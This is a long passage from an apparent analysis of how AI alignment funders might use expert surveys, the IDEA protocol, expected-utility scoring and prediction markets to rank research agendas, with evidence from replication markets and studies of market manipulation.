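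One critic of the survey estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety, and complained that many had been sent memos arguing for one of the priorities they later endorsed. The organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. The critic also noticed that "more or less resources" was ambiguous, because respondents could vote for more of everything if they imagined the whole field growing, but had to vote against something if they imagined dividing a fixed budget.

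An earlier survey with open recruitment found similar favourites to O'Brien and colleagues' survey of invited researchers. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the responses of about 125 alignment researchers, recruited mostly through forum posts with the promise of a $40 donation for each eligible response. They rated evaluations and interpretability as the most promising directions and theory as the least. They also predicted the community's ranking accurately, so a funder could have learned much of that ranking by asking a few well-connected researchers.

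The same researchers generally doubted that current work was on track to solve alignment or that it covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio suspected they favoured evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. The company has an interest in this explanation, since it pursues neglected approaches itself.

Consensus documents present common ground instead of a ranking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was revised through several rounds of participants' comments to capture points of broad agreement. This can help a government enter the field, but a funder choosing between disputed agendas needs to know where researchers disagree and why.

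### Averaging probabilities

Experts commit to more definite answers when asked for probabilities than when asked for ratings. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Of these experts, 79% completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, participants divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments adopt pragmatic safety measures.

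Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With the safety measures, only five risks stayed above 10%. A funder needs paired estimates like these, but these describe a whole package of measures. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, so their ranking of risks can't be used to rank research.

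The study also shows how much a ranking can depend on who rates which risks. Experts judged severity only for risks within their expertise, which may have been the ones that worried them most. But all of them could choose their top three concerns from the full list, and overreliance on AI ranked eighth by that measure and 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar risks may have seemed more salient, or that experts cared about things the severity scale left out.

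### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") includes a modified Delphi procedure, according to *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. The protocol began as a way to improve biosecurity decisions for the Australian government, and ecologists use it when they have to make a decision without enough data.

The organiser first recruits a varied group, which for an alignment agenda would include people who work on rival approaches. Hemming and Burgman (2018), in *Who to Trust?*, warn against picking the most eminent person available, because years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings don't predict how well someone will answer uncertain questions.

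Each expert then investigates the question alone and privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. Considering both extremes makes people look for reasons they might be wrong, which reduces overconfidence. The organiser shows the group how the answers compare, and a facilitator leads a discussion in which the experts explain their evidence and check whether they understood the question the same way. They then give a second private estimate, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public. Finally, the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, for example by taking the mean, so the experts don't have to agree.

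Suppose five researchers estimate the chance that someone will publish a method that beats random sampling at predicting a trained network's rare behaviours. Their first answers are 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 80%, with a mean of 29%. The researcher who answered 80% thought that networks with random weights would count. After learning in the discussion that they don't, this researcher changes the answer to 25%. If the others keep theirs, the mean falls to 18%. The median is 20% both times, so using it would have protected the funder from this misunderstanding, but not from one shared by most of the group.

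*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. The second round and the pooling of answers both improved accuracy. Researchers have also used the protocol to predict, with some success, which published findings would replicate. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset covers 4,000 claims, with the judgements combined in 38 ways. A funder should choose one of these in advance, or it will be tempted to pick whichever supports the grant it already wants to make.

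The protocol can run by email, which keeps it fairly cheap, but every question still needs a facilitator and two answers from each expert. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes building the protocol into peer review, where reviewers already read the work. A grantmaker that uses outside reviewers could do the same at little extra cost. A grantmaker that decides as quickly as Coefficient Giving does would probably have to reserve the protocol for its largest grants.

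### Multiplying chances by values

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, has asked reviewers to forecast how likely a proposal is to achieve its results and how valuable those results would be. It piloted this approach with Metaculus, a forecasting site, on life sciences proposals for focused research organisations. These are non-profits set up to solve a well-defined problem that neither universities nor companies have much reason to work on.

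Wu and Dworkin, in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, explain the method. The organisers worked with each proposal's authors to define two outcomes. Reviewers estimated the probability *P* of each outcome if the proposal received funding, along with its value *u*. If the outcomes are separate and their values simply add up, the expected utility of the proposal is

*u*₁*P*₁ + *u*₂*P*₂

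Wu and Dworkin's own formula for this case also subtracts a term for the chance that both outcomes happen, but that is a slip, since the joint terms in their derivation cancel out. If the second outcome builds on the first and its value includes the first's, the sum becomes

*u*₁*P*₁ + (*u*₂ − *u*₁)*P*₂

Reviewers scored scientific and social impact from 1 to 10, with each extra point representing twice as much impact. A score of 4 represents 2⁴ = 16 units of impact, and a score of 9 represents 512. Wu and Dworkin chose this scale because a few projects in science have an outsized effect. A formula combines the scientific and social scores into one.

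Suppose there are two hypothetical alignment proposals, each with two milestones, the second building on the first. The low-risk proposal would adapt a working monitor to a new kind of AI agent, while the high-risk one would develop a general test for deception.

| Proposal | First milestone | Second milestone | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% chance, score 4 | 70% chance, score 5 | 16 × 0.9 + (32 − 16) × 0.7 = 25.6 |
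| Risky | 40% chance, score 4 | 10% chance, score 9 | 16 × 0.4 + (512 − 16) × 0.1 = 56.0 |

The risky proposal is worth more than twice as much, although it will probably miss both milestones. A funder has to convert the scores into units of impact before multiplying. Multiplying the raw scores instead would favor the safe proposal by 4.3 to 2.1. A funder could easily make this mistake because Wu and Dworkin use the same symbol for the score and for the value in the sum.

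If the true chance of the second milestone were below about 4%, instead of the estimated 10%, the safe proposal would be better. Showing that reviewers can tell a 4% chance from a 10% chance would take a long record of similar forecasts, and few alignment grants are similar enough to provide one.

The full method also subtracts the expected utility without the grant. The pilot omitted this step, on the assumption that nobody else would do the work. That assumption was plausible for focused research organisations but would often be wrong in alignment, where several large funders look at the same proposals.

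Reviewers can also split the chance of success into the chance that a result is possible and the chance that the proposed method will find it. This could be useful for an agenda that depends on one assumption. For example, if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false, many projects built on it may fail together, so spreading money among them gives little protection.

Two simplifications in the pilot would cause more trouble for alignment research. Reviewers gave no value to failed projects, although these can teach other researchers what to avoid. They also considered only outcomes specified in advance, which suits an organisation with a fixed goal better than an agenda whose researchers may change direction. A panel of experts was to judge the actual impact at the end. Wu and Dworkin wrote their paper while the pilot was still running, and it has no results on the reviewers' accuracy.

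### Whom to ask

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence on whether a funder should ask specialists or good general forecasters. Its 169 participants in 2022 included experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

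On four questions about AI progress, experts were more accurate than superforecasters, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% compared with 9.7%. For example, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. But experts weren't better on technology in general. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, experts by more. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

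One explanation is that experts expect faster progress in their own fields, which was right for AI benchmarks and wrong for carbon capture. An alignment agenda might turn out like either, so a funder would do better to include both kinds of forecaster than to rely on alignment researchers alone. Taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, a larger gain than choosing one group over the other.

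Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk by 2100, so the best forecasters did not share a distinctive long-term view that a funder could adopt. Hemming and Burgman recommend giving more weight to experts who do well on related questions. For alignment, those would have to be questions about which research succeeds, because predicting benchmark scores may be a different skill.

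Peer reviewers' scores are the forecasts that science funders use most, and the largest studies of their accuracy cover grants from the US National Institutes of Health. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the agency made between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. Better scores were still associated with better results among applicants with similar track records and institutions, so the scores reflected more than the applicants' reputations.

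Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) then reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20% of applications, and found that the scores were poor at separating more productive grants from less productive ones. Reviewers may be able to reject weak proposals without being able to rank strong ones, which is the harder task facing a funder with several good agendas and money for one. Both studies measured success mainly by publications and citations. They also covered only funded grants, so they can't show what the rejected proposals would have achieved.

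## How a market sets a price, and what happens with few traders

In a prediction market run like an ordinary exchange, a trade happens only when one person's offer to buy matches another's offer to sell, which might take weeks on a question about infra-Bayesianism. Markets on obscure questions therefore often use an automated market maker, a program that will always trade at a price set by a formula. A sponsor, such as a funder who wants the forecast, provides the money it trades with. In a randomised comparison with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that markets with such a program were more accurate than markets that matched buyers with sellers, especially on questions with little trading.

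### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The program in that comparison used Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. It sells YES shares, which pay 1 unit if the event happens, and NO shares, which pay 1 unit if it doesn't. If traders hold *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, the cost function is

*C* = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

and a trader pays whatever amount the purchase adds to *C*. The current price of a YES share is

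e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

which always lies between 0 and 1, so people can read it as a probability. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on markets in combined bets, gives both formulas.

The sponsor chooses *b*, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. Doubling *b* doubles both the cost of any given move and the most the sponsor can lose, which is *b* ln 2 on a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%. *C* starts at *b* ln 2, so at any point traders have paid in a total of *C* − *b* ln 2. The sponsor owes either *y* or *n* at the end, and *C* is larger than both, so the shortfall can't exceed *b* ln 2, or about 69 units when *b* is 100. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) treats this loss as the price of information, because the sponsor loses money to traders who know something. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss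 Market Makers* (2012) proves that no formula can guarantee a certain level of liquidity without accepting a certain worst-case loss.

Suppose *b* is 100 and the price is 27%, as it was for natural abstractions in 2024. A trader who rightly believes that the chance is 50% buys about 99 YES shares, which raises the price to 50%. The shares cost 100 × ln(0.73/0.50), or about 38 units, and pay out about 50 on average, so the trader expects to gain 12. The sponsor loses the same amount on average, since it loses 62 if the event happens and gains 38 if it doesn't.

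Manifold uses a different formula. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) explain in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that its program holds a pool of both kinds of share. If the market opened at 50%, the program sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. This hardly changes the example. With a pool that would contain 100 of each share at 50%, the same trade costs about 39 units and has an expected gain of about 13.

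### What waiting costs a trader

The trader's 38 units stay in the market until the question resolves, unless other people move the price and the trader sells early. At 5% interest, 38 units would have earned about 8 over four years. Subtracting that leaves an expected profit of 4 units, with an even chance of losing all 38, and the trader may have spent days reading about the agenda.

A trader who accounts for lost interest will stop buying before the price reaches 50%. At 5% annual interest over four years, a share with an even chance of paying 1 is worth at most 0.5/1.05⁴, or about 0.41, today. Similarly, a trader who is certain that an agenda will fail shouldn't pay more than about 0.82 for a NO share, so they have no reason to push the price of YES below 18%.

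| Years until the question resolves | Highest YES price that a trader who believes 50% will pay | Lowest YES price at which a trader certain of failure will still bet on NO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | 9% |
| 4 | 41% | 18% |
| 10 | 31% | 39% |

When a market on an agenda takes years to resolve, its price can therefore stay wrong even if a trader knows better. If most agendas have a low chance of success, their prices will tend to be too high, and a funder could mistake a hopeless agenda for a long shot. Play money on Manifold earns no interest, but traders still have a reason not to tie it up for years, because they could bet it on questions that resolve next month. The wait doesn't explain every odd price. In June 2026, with four months left, the natural abstractions market stood at 13%, although a trader who was certain it would resolve NO could have profited by pushing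 the price down to about 2%.

Paying interest on traders' stakes would solve this problem, and questions that resolve sooner would reduce it. More liquidity doesn't solve it, because a larger *b* increases the expected gain and the lost interest in the same proportion.

Liquidity does help to pay for research. When *b* is 100, a trader in the four-year example who buys until the price reaches 41% expects to gain about 5.7 units after interest. If studying the agenda took 20 hours and the trader valued their time at $100 an hour, *b* would have to be about $35,000 for the expected gain to cover that time. The sponsor would then risk losing up to $25,000 on a single question.

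### A market with 29 traders

Tailcalled's natural abstractions question had 29 traders in September 2024. One of them had subsidised the market and regretted it, because nobody seemed to respond to the incentive and people hardly varied their bets. This person felt like pushing the price to one extreme to see if anyone was paying attention.

A subsidy increases what a well-informed trader can win, but this is partly offset because it also takes a larger bet to move the price. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* therefore advises sponsors to check that the price is roughly right before they add money. If *b* were 1,000 instead of 100, the 38-unit bet in the example would move the price from 27% to only about 30%. That is useful if the bet was a whim, and such noise is the problem that liquidity fixes best. But if the bettor knew something and had only 38 units to spend, the price would not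 reflect most of that knowledge.

Christiansen (2007), in *Prediction Markets*, saw this in small markets on British and international rowing races. He offered no prizes, and 183 people traded. In one market with ten crews, only five people traded, placing one bet each, and the favourite's price rose only from 10% to 18%. Across the markets with 15 or fewer traders, favourites won more often than their prices implied, because there were too few traders to move prices far enough to reflect their beliefs. Markets with 16 or more traders were well calibrated.

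Christiansen's results are weak evidence for a general minimum of sixteen traders. He had only 38 usable markets, and most of their 399 prices were below 5%. His traders also learned the results within weeks, and many had rowed in the races or knew the crews. A market with 29 traders who have only skimmed a few forum posts may do much worse.

Who trades seems to matter more than how many people trade. The Jerusalem Post describes a study by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, in which about 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. In a market of 29 traders, 3% is less than one person. The share may be higher in a market on an alignment agenda, because casual gamblers have little reason to join, but the market could still have no well-informed traders if one person stayed away. *Crowd Prediction Systems* also found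 that small groups did best when made up of the most accurate forecasters, and Overcoming Bias' *Elite-Only Financial Markets* notes that the top 2% did equally well in markets and in polls. A funder could select traders this way only after enough alignment questions had resolved to show who the best forecasters were.

Less informed traders are still useful because their losses reward the people who do the research. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* notes that uninformed trades push prices away from the right value, but that without them, traders would make less money by correcting the price. A subsidy can replace that money. According to *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?*, Manifold adds 20 units of subsidy for each new trader up to the hundredth. Obscure questions attract few traders, so they get the smallest subsidies even though they need them most.

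No subsidy will correct a mistake that all the traders share. In an informal survey that Rasooly and Rozzi cite, most Manifold users were interested in the rationalist movement, the community around LessWrong, where Wentworth publishes much of his work on natural abstractions. If traders read the same posts and trust the same few people, their errors will be similar. As a rough guide, suppose the errors of any two traders have a correlation of *r*. Averaging *n* of them is then only as accurate as averaging

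*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent traders. With a correlation of 0.5, 29 traders are worth about two independent ones, and so are 290. A funder would gain more by recruiting a few people from outside, such as statisticians or sceptics of the whole field, than by attracting hundreds more readers of the same forum.

### Moving the price on purpose

Rasooly and Rozzi tried a milder version of the subsidiser's idea on 817 other Manifold markets, which had an average of 27 traders. They randomly pushed each price up by five percentage points, pushed it down by five or left it alone. Each push cost at most 200 units of play money, worth $2 at Manifold's rate. If traders had known the right price, they would have quickly undone the change.

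Other traders only partly reversed the price changes that Rasooly and Rozzi made. The gap between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down started at 10 points and shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days. In markets with more traders than the median, 33% of the change disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in the others. The reversal was 47% where Metaculus had the same question and 23% where it didn't. Both differences are only weakly significant, but they fit the explanation that people treat the price as evidence. A trader who sees 32% instead of 27% may assume that someone else has information, particularly if there is no other forecast to check. Agenda markets rarely have a counterpart on another site. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions that would resolve after 2025 because other platforms have few such markets, but they acknowledge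 that very long-running markets may be relatively easy to manipulate.

Earlier research had mostly concluded that manipulation fades quickly. Christiansen's rowing markets suggest that how long it lasts depends on the number of traders. In a market with seven traders, someone's opening bet raised one crew's price from about 6% to 69%, and the 12 later trades weren't enough to bring it down. In a market with 89 traders, a crew's price rose from near zero to 75% and fell back, then rose to 38% and fell back again, all within an hour. In the computer simulation in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a biased trader moved the price in proportion to their share of the money, and the effect lasted longer when the other traders followed the crowd.

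One confident trader can also hold a price in place. In the natural abstractions market, somebody mentioned an order to bet 4,000 units on NO at 40%, with further orders above that. An optimist would have had to spend about 2,700 units to get past the first order. That was only $27 at 100 units to the dollar, but few people will pay even that much to correct a play-money price.

Greater liquidity makes it more expensive to push the price away from its right level and gives other traders more reason to push it back. This works only if some of them have their own view of the right price, and it doesn't protect against people who manipulate the result. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines Polymarket contracts on the price of Bitcoin five minutes later. Traders placed large Bitcoin orders at settlement to make their bets win, and stopped once Polymarket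 began to use the average price over 60 seconds. Astral Codex Ten recounts another case, in which a market depended on a research institute's map of the war in Ukraine. Hours before the deadline, the map wrongly showed that Russia had captured a town, and the institute later dismissed a member of staff. A funder's question has a similar weakness if it depends on one person's verdict on one day. Averaging the verdicts of several judges on several dates could reduce that weakness.

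### Forecasters who want the grant

The people who know an agenda best usually work on it, so they would be insiders in a market on it. Scott Alexander argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for anyone who wants accurate forecasts, and many of Christiansen's traders bet on races they were rowing in. But if a funder acts on the price, a researcher may be able to win a grant by raising it, whereas a rower can't win a race by raising the odds.

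*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from a park to a banquet hall if rain is likely. A weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain, even if the mayor pays for accuracy.

The same thing could happen with a small payment for forecasting an agenda. Suppose a funder pays a researcher $1,000 × (1 − squared error) for a forecast and will also give the researcher a $50,000 grant if the forecast is at least 30%. If the researcher believes the true chance is 20%, forecasting 20% earns an average of $840, while forecasting 30% earns an average of $830 plus the grant. The payment for accuracy would have to be 5,000 times larger for the honest forecast to earn as much.

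Boutilier proposes compensating the forecaster for the unwelcome decision, here by paying the researcher $50,000 whenever the forecast leads the funder to reject the agenda. The researcher would then have nothing to gain by exaggerating. To set the payment exactly, the funder must know what each decision is worth to the forecaster. If the funder knows this only approximately, Boutilier can still calculate a limit on how far the forecaster will stray from the truth and how much the funder will lose as a result. Few funders would pay researchers as much for a rejection as for a grant, so a more practical approach is to find out who has a stake and discount or exclude their forecasts.

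A market gives some protection against exaggeration that a single forecaster can't, because other people can profit by correcting the price. In the deep market from earlier, where *b* is $35,000, pushing the price from 20% to 30% would cost the researcher about $900 on average. An outsider who pushed it back would expect to gain about the same, and the researcher would have to pay again to raise it. But if no outsider knows that 20% is right, the researcher could get a $50,000 grant for about $900. When *b* is $100, the same push costs less than $3.

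*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) describes a way to separate what people expect from what they want. Participants first forecast how much each project would benefit outsiders, in a market or a similar betting scheme, and then bid for the project they prefer. With two projects, even the worst stable outcome is close to the best possible one if each person's stake is small compared with the total benefit and the rewards for forecasting are large enough. But the scheme has to pay forecasters according to the benefit that follows, or a proxy for it, and alignment funders have not yet found a good proxy.

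Researchers can also distort a price by withholding what they know. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, gives an example of an expert who receives one clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public gets a clue on Monday. Two different clues together reveal the answer. If the expert trades on Sunday, the public may work out the answer on Monday, so the expert earns more by waiting. An interpretability researcher with half of an important result might delay trading for months for the same reason. Ban shows that paying less for later predictions usually gets experts to report honestly and promptly again, but this can fail when clues fit together as exactly as in this example.

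### Play money, real money and the law

The evidence is mixed on whether play money is a weakness of the existing agenda markets. Rasooly and Rozzi report that events priced near 40% on Manifold happened about 40% of the time, and that the site did better than more traditional prediction markets on the 2022 US midterm elections. They also repeated their experiment on 110 markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and prices were still open to manipulation. Among markets with trades in the previous day, 43% of the experimental price change disappeared in the dollar markets and 51% in the play-money markets.

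Manifold's users did care about money to some extent. When the site announced in April 2024 that its currency would soon be worth a tenth as much in donations to charity, the number of donations to the most popular fund rose more than a hundredfold in a week. Pride and the chance to give a little to charity may be enough to get people to follow an election closely, but they are less likely to get someone to read four years of papers on shard theory. A larger subsidy in the same play money wouldn't change that much.

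The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates real-money contracts on events. On 4 December 2026 it approved a rule for deciding which contracts are against the public interest. According to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026), a two-step test will replace blanket bans. The rule covers contracts tied to terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts and takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). A contract on whether a monitoring method passes a test doesn't obviously fall into any of these categories, but one on whether criminals will use an AI system in an attack might.

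Even where the law allows such contracts, exchanges may have little reason to offer them. Astral Codex Ten reports that sports make up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume, and says that the most important questions are often distant, conditional or hard to resolve. A question about what a grant would achieve for an alignment agenda is usually all three. Manifold's dollar-backed markets lasted only from September 2024 to February 2025.

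From 29 January 2027, American exchanges will also have to collect data on traders' identities, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. Comparing the traders with grant applicants could help to show whether researchers are betting on their own grants. A funder running its own play-money market could require real names.

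## How accurately researchers predict replications and new experiments

The markets on alignment agendas are too few and too recent to show whether their prices are accurate. Replication markets provide better evidence of how well researchers forecast research. In these markets, people bet on whether a published finding will hold up when another team repeats the study on new data. The questions usually resolve within a year or two, and researchers have run enough of these markets to measure their accuracy.

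### How a replication market works

Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran the first of these markets alongside a project that repeated psychology studies, and later projects kept most of the procedure. The replication team picks papers by journal, year and method, and usually takes one main finding from each. It writes a plan that stays close to the original study and asks the original authors to comment on it.

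The team also decides in advance what counts as success. In most projects, the new study has to find an effect in the same direction as the original, with a p-value below 0.05, meaning a result that strong would be unlikely if there were no real effect. The early projects mostly recruited enough participants to have about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported (90% power).

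The organisers then recruit forecasters, mostly academics, through mailing lists, blogs and social media. Each forecaster first fills in a private survey, giving the probability that each finding will replicate. The market then opens for about two weeks, and forecasters trade with an automated market maker that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule. They can read the original paper and the replication plan. When the results arrive, a YES contract pays one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, and the organisers convert the tokens into money.

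The organisers give each trader the tokens, typically worth $50, so traders don't risk their own money or forgo interest on it while they wait. In the economics project, 97 traders received $50 each, or about $270 for each of the 18 findings. That is far below the $25,000 at risk in the earlier four-year example, partly because a trader can form a view of a finding by reading one paper and one plan.

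### The first four projects

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts from four projects, covering 103 findings. It counted a final market price or average survey answer of 50% or more as a prediction that the finding would replicate. Each row of the table compares the accuracy of these predictions with the best score possible from giving the same answer for every finding in that row.

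| Source of the findings | Findings | Replicated | Right with one constant answer | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 40 | 15 | 25 | 28 | 23 |
| Economics journals | 18 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 11 | 13 | 18 | 16 |
| *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| All four | 103 | 50 | 53 | 75 | 68 |

The markets correctly predicted 73% of the outcomes and the surveys 66%. Since 49% of the findings replicated, always answering no would have been right 51% of the time. The markets beat this by 22 percentage points and the surveys by 15. The gain varied a lot between projects. In economics, neither method beat always answering yes, and in the first psychology project the survey did worse than always answering no. But the better constant answer is a harder standard to beat than a coin toss, because choosing it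 requires knowing the replication rate, which the forecasters didn't know in advance.

Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, and survey averages had 0.56 (1 would be a perfect correlation). The seven-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The markets also had a smaller average error (0.38 compared with 0.42), and that difference is harder to attribute to chance. About 65% of the improvement in the markets' forecasts came in the first hour of trading and 90% within the first week, so a funder copying this design would gain little from keeping the market open longer than a week.

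Both methods overestimated the replication rate. The average price was 63% and the average survey answer 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Low prices were therefore much more informative than high ones. Of the 31 findings that the markets priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, while about a third of the others failed. Gordon and colleagues note that some of those failures may have been false negatives, because the replications in two of the projects had limited statistical power.

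Much of the forecasters' information may have come from the original paper's p-value. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or below (the strong group) replicated 74% of the time, and those with higher p-values (the weak group) only 28% of the time. The published rates imply that the strong group had 46 findings and the weak group 57. Predicting success for the strong group and failure for the weak one would have been right 75 times out of 103, as often as the markets. The prices still contained more information than this rule, since they distinguished between likely and very likely successes, and the rule's correlation with the outcome was only 0.46. But a funder assessing published findings could get most of the benefit by using this rule, without paying for a market.

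### Three thousand papers and 37 tests

The largest replication forecasting effort was part of SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The programme manager who proposed it imagined a kind of credit score for science (Zimmer, *The New York Times*, 2026). Two teams forecast whether findings from about 3,000 social science papers would replicate. One team, Replication Markets, used surveys followed by markets, and the other, repliCATS, used the IDEA protocol.

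Replicating all 3,000 papers was not feasible. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, expected about 100 replications with newly collected data and 150 with existing data, so most bets would never pay out. They worried that traders would concentrate on the claims they thought likely to be tested. There was also much less trading per claim than in the four early projects, which averaged 76 trades per finding. In the first round, 218 people made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or about six per claim.

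*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) checked forecasts from two teams, one using prediction markets and the other structured groups, against 37 independent, high-powered replications. Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76, which means either would rank a paper that replicated above one that didn't about three times in four. Median accuracy was 73% for the markets (27 of 37 correct) and 68% for the structured groups (25 of 37), a difference of only two papers. With so few papers, sampling error alone gives the markets' accuracy a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 85%.

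The programme's press release, the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives higher success rates of 78% for the markets and 76% for the groups, but these come from the best-performing metric for each method. It also seems to have swapped the two figures, because the ranges that Mody and colleagues report alongside their medians are 68% to 76% for the markets and 59% to 78% for the groups.

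*repliCATS-SCORE* tested 38 ways of combining judgements on 37 papers, and the best score was probably partly due to luck, so the medians are a better guide for a funder.

How much the forecasts improve on guessing depends on the share of papers that replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports that 49% of the 164 papers in SCORE's replications replicated by the usual test of significance. If the 37 papers were similar, predicting the same result for every paper would have been right about half the time. The forecasts would then have improved on that by around 20 percentage points, which is close to the gain in the earlier projects.

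In other results from SCORE, Zimmer reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on a larger set of 132 replications, which would narrow the confidence interval to about 68% to 82%. However, Abatayo and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.23 between replicability and the programme's various predictions, ranging from −0.10 to 0.47, in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*. Those predictions include the machine forecasts, which were less reliable. An AUC of 0.76 would normally correspond to a correlation of about 0.45, near the top of that range.

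Some forecasts that were scored as wrong may have been right, because a replication can give the wrong verdict. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of replication success and got replication rates from 29% to 75%, depending on the measure. López-Nicolás (2026) simulated studies like SCORE's and found that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information for a definite verdict. If a replication gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, a forecaster who is right about the truth 80% of the time will be scored as right 74% of the time.

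A smaller project had weaker results. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered well-known studies of social psychology and decision making that students at the University of Hong Kong repeated. The markets' forecasts had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69). The survey's forecasts had a correlation of 0.26 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.58), so the survey may have contained no useful information.

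The markets and the survey each predicted 18 of the 28 replication outcomes correctly. Sixteen findings replicated, so predicting success every time would have been correct 16 times. The markets' Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24, while a constant forecast of 57% would have scored 0.245. The correlation between market forecasts and outcomes was 0.08 in the first round of 12 studies and 0.56 in the second round of 16. That difference could easily be chance, so a dozen questions are too few to justify trusting or dismissing a forecasting method.

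### Experiments that nobody had run before

Alignment funders usually pay for new work, so markets on new experiments are more relevant to them than markets on replications. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) tested such markets in DARPA's Next Generation Social Science programme (NGS2). They opened markets on 22 hypotheses about what motivates groups to innovate under competition and uncertainty. Trading closed in November 2019, before other researchers began testing the hypotheses in an online game with about 3,300 players.

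A hypothesis counted as supported if the effect went in the expected direction and the data were at least ten times as likely under the hypothesis as under a specified alternative. Viganola and colleagues hoped for 50 traders and got 39, nearly all academics. Neither the markets nor the survey predicted the results well. The correlation with the outcome was 0.31 for the markets and 0.14 for the survey, and with 22 hypotheses, neither was distinguishable from zero.

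The average market price implied a 58% chance that a hypothesis would be supported, but only six of the 22 were. With a cut-off of 50%, the prices predicted 11 results correctly, while predicting no support every time would have been correct for 16. The prices had a mean Brier score of about 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every hypothesis.

The markets ranked the hypotheses better than the survey did, with published prices giving an AUC of about 0.70, compared with 0.59. With only six successes, the true figure for the markets could be anywhere from no better than guessing to nearly perfect. Averaging each market's price over the second half of the trading period, instead of using the last price, raised the correlation to 0.48. A funder using a thinly traded market should probably average prices the same way.

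New experiments may still be predictable despite the poor results. Viganola and colleagues mention an earlier project in which researchers' forecasts of effect sizes in new studies correlated at 0.71 with the results. Their possible reasons for the NGS2 failure include the small sample, the unfamiliar statistical test and the lack of an original p-value to go by. More evidence should come from The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, which will score computer models on trials whose results were not available to them.

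### What the forecasters know

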